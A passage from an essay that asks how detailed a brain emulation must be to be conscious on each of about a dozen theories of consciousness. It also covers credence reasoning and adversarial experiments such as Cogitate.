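Nobody knows that, so a builder has to copy the brain from the bottom up. They simulate neurons and synapses, and the broadcast has to arise from these as it does in the brain, rather than being written into the program. In the brain, the broadcast starts with an abrupt "ignition". Chandaria and colleagues describe this as a critical mass of neurons that excite one another locking into self-sustaining activity, which spreads across the cortex.

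Small errors can prevent ignition. Suppose, for illustration, that a burst of activity travels round a loop of brain areas and grows by 5% each time. After twenty rounds it is 2.7 times as strong, and it keeps growing until something stops it. Now suppose an emulation has every neuron and connects them all correctly, but its synapses are all 10% too weak. Each round multiplies the activity by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, so after twenty rounds less than a third of it is left and ignition doesn't happen.

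The strength and duration of a synapse's signal depend on its receptors. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the brain version of the theory, has built computer models of ignition whose feedback connections use a slow kind called NMDA receptors. Their effect lasts long enough to help activity sustain itself. They also respond to the local voltage of the receiving cell, which a point neuron represents only crudely. A bottom-up emulation may therefore need level 4 with very well-measured synapses, or level 5 or 6, to meet a condition whose critical level is 2 or 3.

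The finer of these is the simulation level, which is the level an emulation has to simulate for a theory's condition to occur in it. It depends partly on what the builder knows, since a simple formula may replace the receptors once somebody works out what they contribute. The critical level doesn't change with the builder's knowledge, because it depends on what consciousness is.

### Theories about information processing

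The philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Seeing a red apple is unconscious until the brain also represents something like "I am seeing a red apple". Critics ask whether this second representation has to be conscious too. If it does, it needs a third, and so on without end. If it doesn't, it is unclear how it could make another state conscious.

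Higher-order theory suits emulation well. In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum points out that many kinds of machinery could monitor a mental state, and he can't think of a higher-order theorist who isn't a functionalist. A description at levels 1 to 3 could capture this monitoring, but an emulation that copies a brain from the bottom up would still have to simulate the neurons that do the monitoring, which probably means level 4 or finer.

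Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, just as it keeps one of the body's posture to control movement. This model leaves out the neurons and depicts attention as an inner light that falls on things, which is why people believe they have one. An emulation with the same model would describe itself in the same way, and on this theory there is nothing further to copy. The level of detail needed is the same as for higher-order theory. Someone who thinks Graziano has only explained why people *talk* about experience won't be convinced that copying the model is enough.

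According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience depends on feedback within the sensory systems. In vision, signals first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas, which pick out features such as colour and shape without any experience. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, forming a loop. Local loops are enough, with no need for a brain-wide broadcast. A level 3 model can represent groups of neurons that feed back to one another, so the critical level could be that coarse, although a bottom-up emulation needs level 4 or finer to get the loops running properly. But feedback loops occur all over the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with experience, so Lamme has to specify which loops produce it, and the answer might depend on finer detail.

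Predictive processing is the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Most of this work explains what people experience but leaves open why they experience anything. Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria add the condition that the brain's finished model of the world must become an input to the processes that produced it, somewhat as speakers hear their own voices. This condition is again a pattern of information flow, with a critical level of about 2 or 3 and a simulation level of 4 to 6.

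All of these conditions look achievable in software, but some of the theories can also be read more strictly. Chandaria and colleagues note that ignition is a physical event in the brain, in which neurons drive one another. Someone could hold that consciousness requires this physical event, and that a computer calculating an ignition doesn't produce one, just as a computer simulating a fire doesn't produce a fire. Recurrent and predictive theories can be read the same way. If this stricter reading is correct, an emulation on an ordinary computer fails the condition at every level of detail.

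### Timing, clusters and dendrites

Some theories concern what particular neurons do and when. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that neurons representing parts of the same object fire in sync, roughly 40 times a second, and that this synchrony binds the parts into one conscious experience. A level 3 model averages activity over time and can lose this timing, so the critical level would be 4. The rhythm depends on how quickly inhibitory synapses switch off, which a level 4 emulation could reproduce given good measurements. In 2003 Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient, so a 40-cycle rhythm wouldn't prove that an emulation is conscious.

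Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi looked for a "dynamic core", a cluster of neurons, mostly in the cortex and thalamus, whose membership changes from moment to moment. For a few hundred milliseconds at a time, its members affect one another much more strongly than they affect the rest of the brain. The cluster must also have an enormous number of possible states, which rules out a seizure, where most neurons do the same thing. One could describe such a cluster at level 3 or 4, but since nobody specifies its members in advance, a builder would have to simulate individual neurons at level 4 or 5 and let the cluster form.

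Dendritic integration theory is the only one of these theories that gives a clear reason to emulate at level 5. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum based it on large pyramidal neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex. These cells receive sensory signals near the cell body and feedback from other brain areas at the far end of a long dendrite. According to the theory, conscious processing depends on the cells combining the two. In mice, Suzuki and Larkum found that several general anaesthetics cut off the far end of the dendrite from the cell body, as one would expect if the theory were correct.

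A point neuron has no far end, so it can't meet this condition as stated. A compartment model can, possibly with only two compartments per neuron. A programmer could also give each point neuron a formula that produces the same output as the combined signals would. That might be enough if consciousness needs only the result of the combining, but not if the combining has to happen in a dendrite. The evidence from anaesthetics doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

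### Integrated information theory and the computer's wiring

Tononi later developed integrated information theory, which has a very different consequence for emulation. He starts from features of experience, such as each experience being specific and unified, and looks for physical systems with matching features. On this theory, consciousness belongs to a system's cause-effect structure, which consists of all the ways in which the present states of its physical parts, alone and together, limit what the system's past could have been and what its future can be.

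Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure a system loses when divided at its weakest point. A heap of sand loses almost nothing, so its Φ is about zero. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two networks of six on-off units from work by Larissa Albantakis and colleagues. In one, the signals mostly travel one way, and Φ is 0.48 "ibits", the theory's unit. In the other, the units feed back to one another in a dense but varied pattern, and Φ is 11,452 ibits. Both networks have the same number of units, so the difference comes from how the units connect.

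A program that simulates the second network doesn't give the computer those connections. The program's variables may depend on one another in a rich pattern, but running it doesn't rewire the transistors that store and update them. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch expect a digital computer to have very low Φ, regardless of the number or speed of its transistors, because each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny fraction of the others. They conclude that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious.

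Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues (2024) designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate a network of four on-off units with dense feedback. The computer always produces the same outputs as the network. Chandaria and colleagues report that the network has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, while the computer has less than 6.

Suppose the four units were a piece of brain tissue, and a builder tried to fix the result by adding ion channels to the simulation, then proteins, then individual molecules. The simulation would have far more numbers to update, and the builder might need more computers, but they would have the same kind of wiring. On this theory, a level 10 emulation on ordinary chips is therefore no more likely to have the original's experiences than a level 4 one. A laboratory that wanted to run tests on an emulated mouse without feelings could use as much detail as it liked, provided that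 it trusted the theory completely.

The four-unit example doesn't settle the matter on its own. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe the two systems as fully equivalent in function, though the theory says they differ in experience. Chandaria and colleagues argue instead that the systems share inputs and outputs but run different algorithms, so a functionalist who cares about the inner steps could accept that they differ in consciousness. But a brain emulation is meant to copy the inner steps too, at least at its chosen level, so the theory's verdict on emulations rests on its basic premise that only the cause-effect structure of the physical parts matters.

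Kanai and Ma argue that a system isn't necessarily unconscious just because it is a simulation. They accept that some simulations exist only through an observer's interpretation. A climate model represents a storm because people read its numbers as pressures and temperatures, and a clever enough way of encoding states can make almost any object appear to follow almost any program. They therefore require the states that carry out a computation to be real distinctions within the machine that affect how it responds when disturbed. They also reject matching behaviour as a sufficient test, because a lookup table with a stored response for every possible history of inputs would pass it.

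They conclude that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then anything with the same organisation has the same consciousness, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that present computers have that organisation. Anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious has to identify what it lacks, and Tononi and his colleagues do so by pointing to the missing connections between the computer's parts. The remaining dispute is over whether to look at the simulated neurons in memory, which affect one another when someone changes their values, or at the transistors underneath, which have only their ordinary, sparse connections.

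### Building the brain's structure into hardware

A builder who takes integrated information theory seriously can change the hardware, for example to neuromorphic chips, which contain physical components that act like neurons and synapses. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas presented a silicon circuit that responds to an electric current with much the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. Newer chips can use memristors, components whose conductivity changes with the current flowing through them, similar to the way a synapse changes with use.

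*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* explains what such a chip might add. A scientific model consists of mathematics and an interpretation, which specifies what each variable measures and which physical process drives the changes. For example, a forest fire can be modelled as a grid of squares that are empty, unburned or burning. A computer running this model simulates the fire because its states match the mathematics. A duplicate would also need the properties and processes that the model describes, in this case real trees that set their neighbours alight. Similarly, a duplicate of neurons needs real voltages that rise and fall through the process the model describes. The paper argues that analogue chips with memristors could achieve this for simple models of neural computation.

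The restriction to simple models matters because something duplicates a brain only relative to a particular model. A chip could duplicate a network of point neurons perfectly and contain nothing that corresponds to a dendrite. The builder therefore still has to choose a level of detail, even with better hardware. Under integrated information theory, the relevant parts are those at whichever physical scale gives the largest Φ. If that scale is the neuron, the hardware needs one unit per neuron with the right connections, and it can leave out the molecules.

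"Neuromorphic" can mean anything from analogue circuits to standard digital hardware that engineers have optimised for parallel work, so the label doesn't show whether a system's neurons are physically separate units or numbers that a shared processor updates in turn. The neuron count doesn't show this either, even for a large system such as SpiNNaker2, which can have up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish brain.

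### Fields, living bodies and quantum events

Substrate views all imply that software on an ordinary computer isn't enough for consciousness, but for different reasons. Johnjoe McFadden locates consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. When many neurons fire together, their small fields add up to a larger one, which combines their information in one place and slightly influences which neurons fire next. McFadden argues that a conventional computer combines information only over time, step by step, and never in a single physical thing. Engineers also design computers to suppress stray fields.

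An emulation at level 5 calculates currents and voltages, so a builder could also simulate the brain's electromagnetic field and its influence on the neurons. That might be necessary to make the emulation behave correctly. But calculating the field's strength doesn't generate a field of the right shape, so meeting McFadden's condition would take hardware that physically generates one.

Life-based theories tie experience to staying alive. In Anil Seth's "beast machine" theory, a well-developed example, the brain predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate and blood sugar, to keep it within safe limits, and feelings are how those predictions seem from the inside. The hierarchy paper, which Seth co-wrote, separates a weaker and a stronger version of his view. In the weaker version, consciousness depends on the function of regulating the body, but only living systems can carry out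 that function. In the stronger version, the function can't be separated from the metabolism that performs it.

An engineer might find a substitute for living tissue if it is only the one known means to an end, but not if the tissue's own activity is part of consciousness. Either way, emulating the brain in more detail on an ordinary computer doesn't help, because nothing in the machine is struggling to stay alive. Adding an emulated body with simulated blood sugar would make the emulation behave more like an animal, but an outside power supply would still keep the computer running.

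The biochemist Nick Lane looks for the origins of feeling in single cells. A cell keeps an electrical difference of about 150 millivolts across a membrane only 5 nanometres thick, a field of 30 million volts per metre. When the cell runs short of energy, the field changes and thousands of proteins change shape with it. In Lane's account, the cell senses its own condition through this physical change, without a separate sensor. A level 7 or 8 emulation could track the proteins, but it would calculate what happens to them rather than undergo the physical change Lane describes.

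The philosopher Ned Block makes a more cautious proposal. In humans, certain functions and certain biological mechanisms always occur together, so nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the functions, the mechanisms or both. His "meat hypothesis" is that the mechanisms matter, and one that might is the way neurons alternate between electrical and chemical signals. He cites comb jellies, possibly the first group to branch off from other animals, which have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. No comb jelly is a strong candidate for consciousness, but many animals with electrochemical nervous systems are. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one group of animals that differs from mammals in many other ways.

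Block also relies on an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a signal afterwards told them which row to report, they could name three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without the signal, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but can access only a few of them. That would be a problem for any theory that equates consciousness with access. Other philosophers dispute this interpretation. Even if Block is right, the experiment doesn't favour biology over every other theory, because local feedback loops could also produce experience that people can't report.

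Quantum theories tie consciousness to physical events that ordinary computers can only describe. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum states build up and then collapse in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons, and that each collapse is a moment of experience. Hartmut Neven of Google instead links experience to the formation of such states. The relevant physics is at level 11, but a level 11 emulation on ordinary chips would contain no quantum states of the right kind. It would also require an impractical amount of computation. Describing n two-state particles exactly can take 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles could need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer might in principle produce the events that either theory requires.

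Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt that the brain works this way. Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in the brain would lose coherence within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues dispute his calculation.

### Mandelbaum's case for sub-neuronal detail

Mandelbaum makes a separate argument that applies to almost every theory. The connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, leaves out serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons work. These neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and every synapse. Mandelbaum thinks enthusiasts for emulation nonetheless expect the connectome to be enough to reproduce a mind.

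*Everything and More* adds hormones to the list, since testosterone and cortisol affect aggression but don't appear in a wiring diagram. Drugs can also quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum finds it implausible that chemistry could change the basic workings of every neuron without affecting the mind.

He concludes that we must choose between a biological theory like Block's and "subneural functionalism", which holds that the mind consists of functions of things smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. He doesn't claim to know which is right, but he thinks either would badly damage the prospects of emulation. The biological theory would rule out conscious software, and subneural functionalism could require a copy accurate molecule by molecule, which might be impossible to compute.

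This is a strong argument against uploading a bare wiring diagram. But the roadmap's level 4 already includes the changing state of each synapse, and level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Serotonin affects neurons through its concentration at their receptors, so these examples support something like level 6 and don't require tracking every molecule.

They also mostly support it as a *simulation* level. Serotonin may change how someone feels by changing which neurons fire, and experience may depend only on the firing. A builder would then have to simulate serotonin, or find a formula for its effects, even if the critical level were 4 or coarser. To support subneural functionalism, Mandelbaum would need a case in which chemistry changes experience while every neuron fires exactly as before. Drugs and hormones don't provide one, because both alter the firing.

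### The five-level hierarchy

The main attempt to arrange all these theories in one scheme is the September 2026 paper by Chandaria and colleagues. They start from the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system does, the procedure it uses, and the physical thing that carries out the procedure. For example, one can sort a list of names by several procedures, on a laptop or with index cards. Many theories of consciousness disagree about the physical part, so the paper divides it into three.

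| Level of the hierarchy | What it describes | Theories that the paper places there | What an emulation would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism, on which being conscious just is behaving in certain ways | The right behaviour |
| Computational | The procedure, or algorithm | Workspace, higher-order, attention schema, recurrent processing, predictive processing | The right software, on any computer |
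| Intrinsic causal structure | How the machine's physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information; stricter readings of workspace, recurrent and predictive theories | Hardware with brain-like connections |
| Organismic | Self-maintenance, regulation of the body, good and bad feelings | Seth's beast machine; John Searle's biological naturalism; biopsychism, on which all and only living things feel | Something close to an artificial organism |
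| Organism and environment | The continuing exchange between a body and its surroundings | Enactivism and related views, on which perceiving is a skilled way of interacting with the world | A body in a suitable environment |

A level is worth distinguishing if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the level above can't capture the properties relevant to that theory. Each level's description contains more information than the one above it. For example, two systems with the same causal structure also have the same algorithm and behaviour, but two systems can run the same algorithm with very different causal structures.

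Chandaria and colleagues treat field theories, quantum theories and Block's hypothesis each as a restriction on what may fill a role at an existing level, rather than as a separate level. For instance, McFadden can agree that consciousness requires tightly integrated physical parts and add that only an electromagnetic field can integrate them. Under such a theory, a system that doesn't meet the restriction isn't conscious, however complete it is otherwise.

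The roadmap's levels specify what the software keeps track of, so a finer level produces a more detailed algorithm. However detailed it is, an emulation on an ordinary computer supplies only the computational level of the hierarchy and the behaviour that follows from it. The levels below that concern what the machine physically is and does, so they don't match the finer levels of the roadmap. A level 10 emulation in a data centre describes a brain's causal structure in great detail, but its own causal structure is that of a data centre. A neuromorphic chip with only point neurons, which corresponds to level 4, might do better on integrated information theory.

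Theories of organism and environment are also hard to place in the ordering, because adding a world around the brain makes the description wider rather than finer, as the paper acknowledges. Mandelbaum thinks this requirement is relatively easy to meet, because anyone who could copy an entire brain could also give it senses, limbs and some objects to handle. Chandaria and colleagues are less sure that a virtual world would be enough, since its resistance and unpredictability are only programmed settings. A robot body would avoid that objection.

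### The theories side by side

The table below matches each theory's condition for consciousness to the roadmap's levels. The level numbers are inferences from those conditions, not claims by the theorists, and better knowledge of the brain could raise or lower them. The last column shows only whether an ordinary computer could meet the theory's condition. "Stated" means that the theory's proponents have taken that position, and "inferred" means that others have drawn it from the theory.

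| Theory | What consciousness needs | Critical level | Simulation level | Could an ordinary computer meet the condition? | Basis for that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Brain-wide broadcast | 2–3 | 4–6 | Yes | Stated by Dehaene and colleagues |
| Higher-order | A representation of one's own mental state | 1–3 | 4–6 | Yes | Inferred by Mandelbaum and by Chandaria and colleagues |
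| Attention schema | A model of one's own attention | 1–3 | 4–6 | Yes | Stated by Graziano |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback loops in the senses | 3 | 4–6 | Yes, unless the loops must be physical | Inferred by Chandaria and colleagues |
| Predictive processing | A world model that feeds back into its own making | 2–3 | 4–6 | Yes, unless the feedback must be physical | Stated in part, since Laukkonen and Chandaria co-wrote both the theory and the hierarchy |
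| Synchrony | Neurons firing in time | 4 | 4–5 | Yes, if the pattern is enough | Inferred from the condition |
| Dynamic core | A tightly linked, highly varied cluster of neurons | 3–4 | 4–5 | Yes, if the pattern is enough | Inferred from the condition |
| Dendritic integration | Feedback and sensory signals combining inside a neuron | 5 | 5 | Yes, if the pattern is enough | Inferred from the condition |
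| Integrated information | Physical parts that strongly constrain one another | The physical scale with the largest Φ | None in software | No | Stated by Tononi and Koch |
| Electromagnetic field | A real field that unites information | The physical field | None in software | No | Stated by McFadden |
| Life-based | A system that works to keep itself alive | The whole organism | None in software | No | Stated by Seth for his own theory |
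| Block's biological theory | The right biological mechanism | Unspecified; perhaps electrochemical signalling | None in software | No | Stated by Block |
| Quantum | Real quantum events | 11 | None in software | No | Stated by Penrose; inferred for Neven |

The table's entries for the dynamic core and dendritic theories are less settled than they look, because the theories' main proponents have since moved towards views less favourable to conscious software. Tononi went on to develop integrated information theory. Aru and Milinkovic now argue that computation in the brain can't be separated from its physical material, though they allow that a non-biological machine might compute in the same way.

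None of the theories in the table requires a simulation level between 7 and 10. Those that software could satisfy seem to need no more than level 6, and under the others, software on ordinary computers wouldn't be conscious at any level. The agreement on levels 4 to 6 may be evidence or only a shared assumption. Either way, a builder can't use any of these theories as they stand to justify going beyond level 6 for the sake of consciousness. The builder would have to argue that an emulation without proteins or single molecules gets the firing of neurons wrong, or that the correct theory hasn't been proposed yet.

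## Whether the theories' agreement on coarse detail justifies confidence

Seven of the thirteen theories in the table above have a critical level of 4 or coarser. On these theories, experience depends on how information moves around the brain, or on which neurons fire and when. Ion channels, proteins and single molecules are not part of what experience is under any of the seven. This agreement may not justify concluding that a level 4 emulation would probably be conscious.

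### The case for trusting the agreement

The theories agree on coarse detail but disagree about what consciousness depends on. Baars tied it to a brain-wide broadcast, Rosenthal to a representation of one's own mental states, and Lamme to feedback within the sensory areas, with no broadcast needed.

The theories also rely on different evidence. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, review how researchers test such theories. Workspace theorists often cite the attentional blink, in which two targets appear in quick succession and people often miss the second. People tend either to see it or to miss it entirely, as one would expect if the broadcast is all-or-nothing. Higher-order theorists can point to experiments in which magnetic pulses to the front of the brain make people worse at judging their own performance without worsening the performance itself.

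When rival theories based on different evidence reach the same conclusion, each adds support. Suppose someone starts with even odds that coarse organisation is all that matters, and each theory is twice as likely to favour that idea if it is true as if it is false. If seven independent theories favoured it, the odds would double seven times, to 128 to 1, a credence above 99%.

That figure assumes independence. If seven newspapers reprint the same agency report, their readers have one source, and the odds are 2 to 1.

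### The shared assumption

Most of these theorists were looking for a function that consciousness performs, or for a pattern of processing that goes with it. Anyone who begins with computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, has already assumed that the material doesn't matter and only has to work out which computation is the right one. So when several functionalists agree that software could be conscious, their agreement partly reflects that shared assumption.

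Popular versions of workspace theory describe sensory and frontal networks competing for control, but Mandelbaum says in *Everything and More* that none of these neural details is essential to the theory. In his view, they most likely describe how humans come to be conscious, and something without such networks could meet the theory's condition for consciousness in another way. Birch also classes workspace theory as computational functionalist.

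The synchrony and dynamic core theories fit this pattern less well, because they began as descriptions of brain activity. But they give someone building an emulation little reason for confidence. Koch helped develop the synchrony theory and Tononi the dynamic core theory, and both now think that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious. A theorist can hold that the brain activity that matters is coarse and still deny that software would have it in the required sense.

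It helps to separate two questions: whether any practicable software could be conscious and, if so, whether level 4 or coarser is enough. "Practicable" excludes programs that nobody could ever run, such as a level 11 simulation of a whole brain. Suppose, for illustration, that a builder has a credence of 0.60 that the answer to the first question is yes and, given that, 0.75 that the answer to the second is yes.

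| Possibility | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Software can be conscious, and level 4 or coarser is enough | 0.60 × 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Software can be conscious, but only at a finer level | 0.60 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| No practicable software can be conscious | 1 − 0.60 | 0.40 |

Suppose three more functionalist theories are published, all with coarse critical levels, and the builder raises the probability that coarse detail is enough if functionalism is true from 0.75 to 0.95. The overall probability rises to 0.57. Even complete certainty that coarse detail is enough under functionalism would only bring it to 0.60. An argument for functionalism itself could have a larger effect. If it raised the probability of functionalism from 0.60 to 0.80, the overall probability would reach 0.60 with no further agreement about levels.

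The case for functionalism is stronger for some mental states than for others. Mandelbaum finds functionalism plausible for beliefs. It is hard to see how a state could count as a belief if perception never caused it, it never combined with desires to produce action, and it never led to any inference. He is much less sure that an experience of green consists in the role it plays. If he is right, the shared assumption is weakest for experience, which is what a builder who cares about consciousness wants to copy.

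The builder also can't get the 0.60 by counting theories. An ordinary computer could meet the conditions of eight of the thirteen theories in the table, at least on some readings, which gives 0.62. But listing Baars's and Dehaene's versions of workspace theory separately would raise the figure to 0.64 without adding any evidence about consciousness.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues face this problem in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) because their model combines thirteen perspectives on consciousness. They describe workspace theory by what its versions have in common, and they weight the perspectives by how plausible experts find them. The choice of weights matters a great deal. In Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The spread comes as much from which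 level of description the assessor thinks is critical as from how they read the evidence about the models.

### What the theories leave out

A cake recipe may give an oven temperature but not an altitude because its author has only baked at sea level. The author hasn't claimed that altitude makes no difference, and a cook in the mountains who reads the recipe that way may end up with a collapsed cake.

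Theories of consciousness leave out details for a similar reason. A theorist explaining why people notice one flash and miss another has no reason to mention proteins, since the same kinds of protein are present both times. Shiller and colleagues point out that most of these theories began as accounts of consciousness in humans, and perhaps closely related species. It is therefore unclear how strictly to apply their requirements to a very different system. Versions of workspace theory also differ in how finely they specify the workspace.

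Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige audit twelve theoretical accounts, recording whether the proponents of each make a prediction about each of ten measurable quantities. They distinguish finding no prediction from finding a stated prediction that the quantity makes no difference. Six accounts explicitly predict something about cortical activity when a person becomes aware of something, and three more do so on a reasonable interpretation. None of the ten quantities concerns the inside of a neuron. The reviewers chose the list, which partly reflects their own theory, but it gives a fair idea of what people in the field argue about.

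The distinction makes the theories' agreement about emulation look weaker. Dehaene and Graziano have said that machines could meet their conditions, and Laukkonen and Chandaria have said something similar about predictive processing. For the other four theories with coarse critical levels, someone else drew the conclusion. Even when a theorist clearly states that some machine could be conscious, a builder can't infer from that which details to keep when copying a brain.

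Some theories of consciousness give only a necessary condition for it. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe one on which the contents of consciousness change only when a person actively samples the world, for example by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. They call the theory minimal because it leaves open what else experience might need. An emulation that met this condition might still lack something else that consciousness requires, so a theory like this can't support the claim that any level of detail is *sufficient*, however coarse the process it describes.

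The theories also try to explain different things. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) describes workspace theory as mainly about access, or how information becomes available for a person to report and use. The theory is less directly concerned with why access should feel like anything. Someone could accept everything it says about access and still think that feeling depends on finer detail.

If the theories describe different parts of one mechanism, counting them like votes is a mistake. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of the main theories, raises this possibility and calls for research that links dendrites, local circuits and brain-wide broadcasts. If consciousness needs both a broadcast, with a critical level of 2 or 3, and the combining of signals inside dendrites, with a critical level of 5, then the critical level of the whole is 5. Six more theories about broadcasts and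 loops wouldn't lower it, because evidence that broadcasts and loops are necessary doesn't show that dendrites are unnecessary.

### The Cogitate experiment

Experiments might make up for what the theories leave out. The largest test of one theory against another is Cogitate, a project that brought together proponents of global workspace theory, proponents of integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025), seven years after the first planning meeting.

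Both sides agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure, and neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each image faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two targets, such as one face and one object. Half of the images in each block came from the other two categories and were irrelevant to the task. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images too.

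Of the participants, 120 had functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the two scanning methods, the teams used a third of the usable data to refine their analysis and reported results from the rest.

Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to take part in the broadcast, while Tononi and his colleagues expected consciousness to depend mainly on areas towards the back.

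| Question | Integrated information theory's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read out what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | At the front as well | They could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% at the front; orientation was clear at the back and mostly missing at the front |
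| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of responses |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The front and the areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither side; a second, exploratory measure found brief links of both kinds |

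The worst result for workspace theory was that the prefrontal electrodes didn't show the expected update when the image disappeared, even though participants' experience plainly changed. Ferrante and colleagues doubt that their methods were too insensitive, because visual areas did respond to the disappearance and prefrontal areas had responded strongly when the image appeared. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. This counts a little less against the theory, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

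The consortium declined to name a winner, and even a clear winner might not have helped a builder much. Ferrante and colleagues explain that each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain that core is located. They tested the proposals about location, so a theorist can move the workspace to another part of the brain and keep the theory. If the broadcast depends less on the prefrontal cortex, a builder will want to be more careful with other areas, but the level of detail needn't change.

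Cogitate's results don't refute the core of integrated information theory. A result that did would have been more useful. The theory denies that software on ordinary computers can have the experiences of the brain it simulates, so refuting it would be a reason to raise the 0.60.

### Why such experiments can't separate the levels

Cogitate studied living human brains, in which brain areas exchanged signals while neurons fired, ion channels opened and closed, and proteins changed shape. Nobody could switch off the processes at one of these levels of detail and keep the rest running as before.

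Take two hypotheses about the same broadcast. H₄ is that the broadcast produces experience whatever happens below level 4, and H₆ is that it does so only if real neurotransmitters, or something that plays their part in the same detail, carry it. For any recording D from a living human brain, Bayes' rule gives:

P(H₄ | D) / P(H₆ | D) = [P(D | H₄) / P(D | H₆)] × [P(H₄) / P(H₆)]

In such a brain, the broadcast and the neurotransmitters always occur together, so both hypotheses predict the same recordings and the term in square brackets that contains D equals 1. Someone who thought H₄ three times as likely as H₆ before the experiment should think the same afterwards. The term would still be 1 if the experiment had 256 million participants instead of 256.

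To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter would have to change the finer detail while every neuron fired exactly as before. Because neurons control the muscles of speech, the person would then give the same answers whether or not their experience had changed. Arguments about replacing neurons one by one start from this difficulty.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe a related problem, called the unfolding argument, for theories that define consciousness by a system's causal structure. Engineers can, in principle, replace a network that has feedback loops with a larger one that has none and behaves identically, including in what it reports about its experience. A theory that requires the loops implies that only the first network is conscious, but no behavioural test could show whether this is correct. Critics reply that the argument relies too heavily on behaviour. The theories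 may survive the argument for that reason, but we would still have no behavioural test of whether they are right.

Several later projects test theories against each other, with similar limits. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the project's own history, mentions registered plans for a second experiment using the same two scanning methods. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record individual neurons, stimulate them electrically and silence them with light. These tests would provide the single-neuron recordings that Cogitate lacked, and could show which neurons matter. But silencing a neuron changes its firing and everything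 that depends on that firing, so the method can't show whether finer detail would matter if the firing stayed the same.

The INTREPID consortium is comparing integrated information theory with two predictive theories, one of them the minimal theory about active sampling. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, a small target at the edge of vision fades from awareness because a moving pattern surrounds it. In one condition, participants then look towards where the target was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves so that their eyes receive the same images. The active sampling theory predicts that the target will reappear sooner when participants move their eyes. Data collection was under way when the protocol appeared in December 2025.

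INTREPID's experiment on the blind spot, the patch of each eye that has no light receptors, comes closer to the builder's problem. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), integrated information theory predicts that differences in how neurons connect will distort a person's sense of space even when those neurons are inactive. Most other theories tie experience to neural activity, so a clear positive result would be surprising. It would favour a theory on which ordinary software fails at every level of detail, and would lower the 0.60 more than the 0.75.

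Progress by this route will be slow. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that there are more than two dozen theories, that each of these projects compares only a few and takes years, and that theorists can revise a theory after a bad result. Such revision is normal in science, but it means that a builder shouldn't expect a series of these projects to rule out all but one theory and so settle how detailed an emulation should be.

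### From a coarse pattern to a working copy

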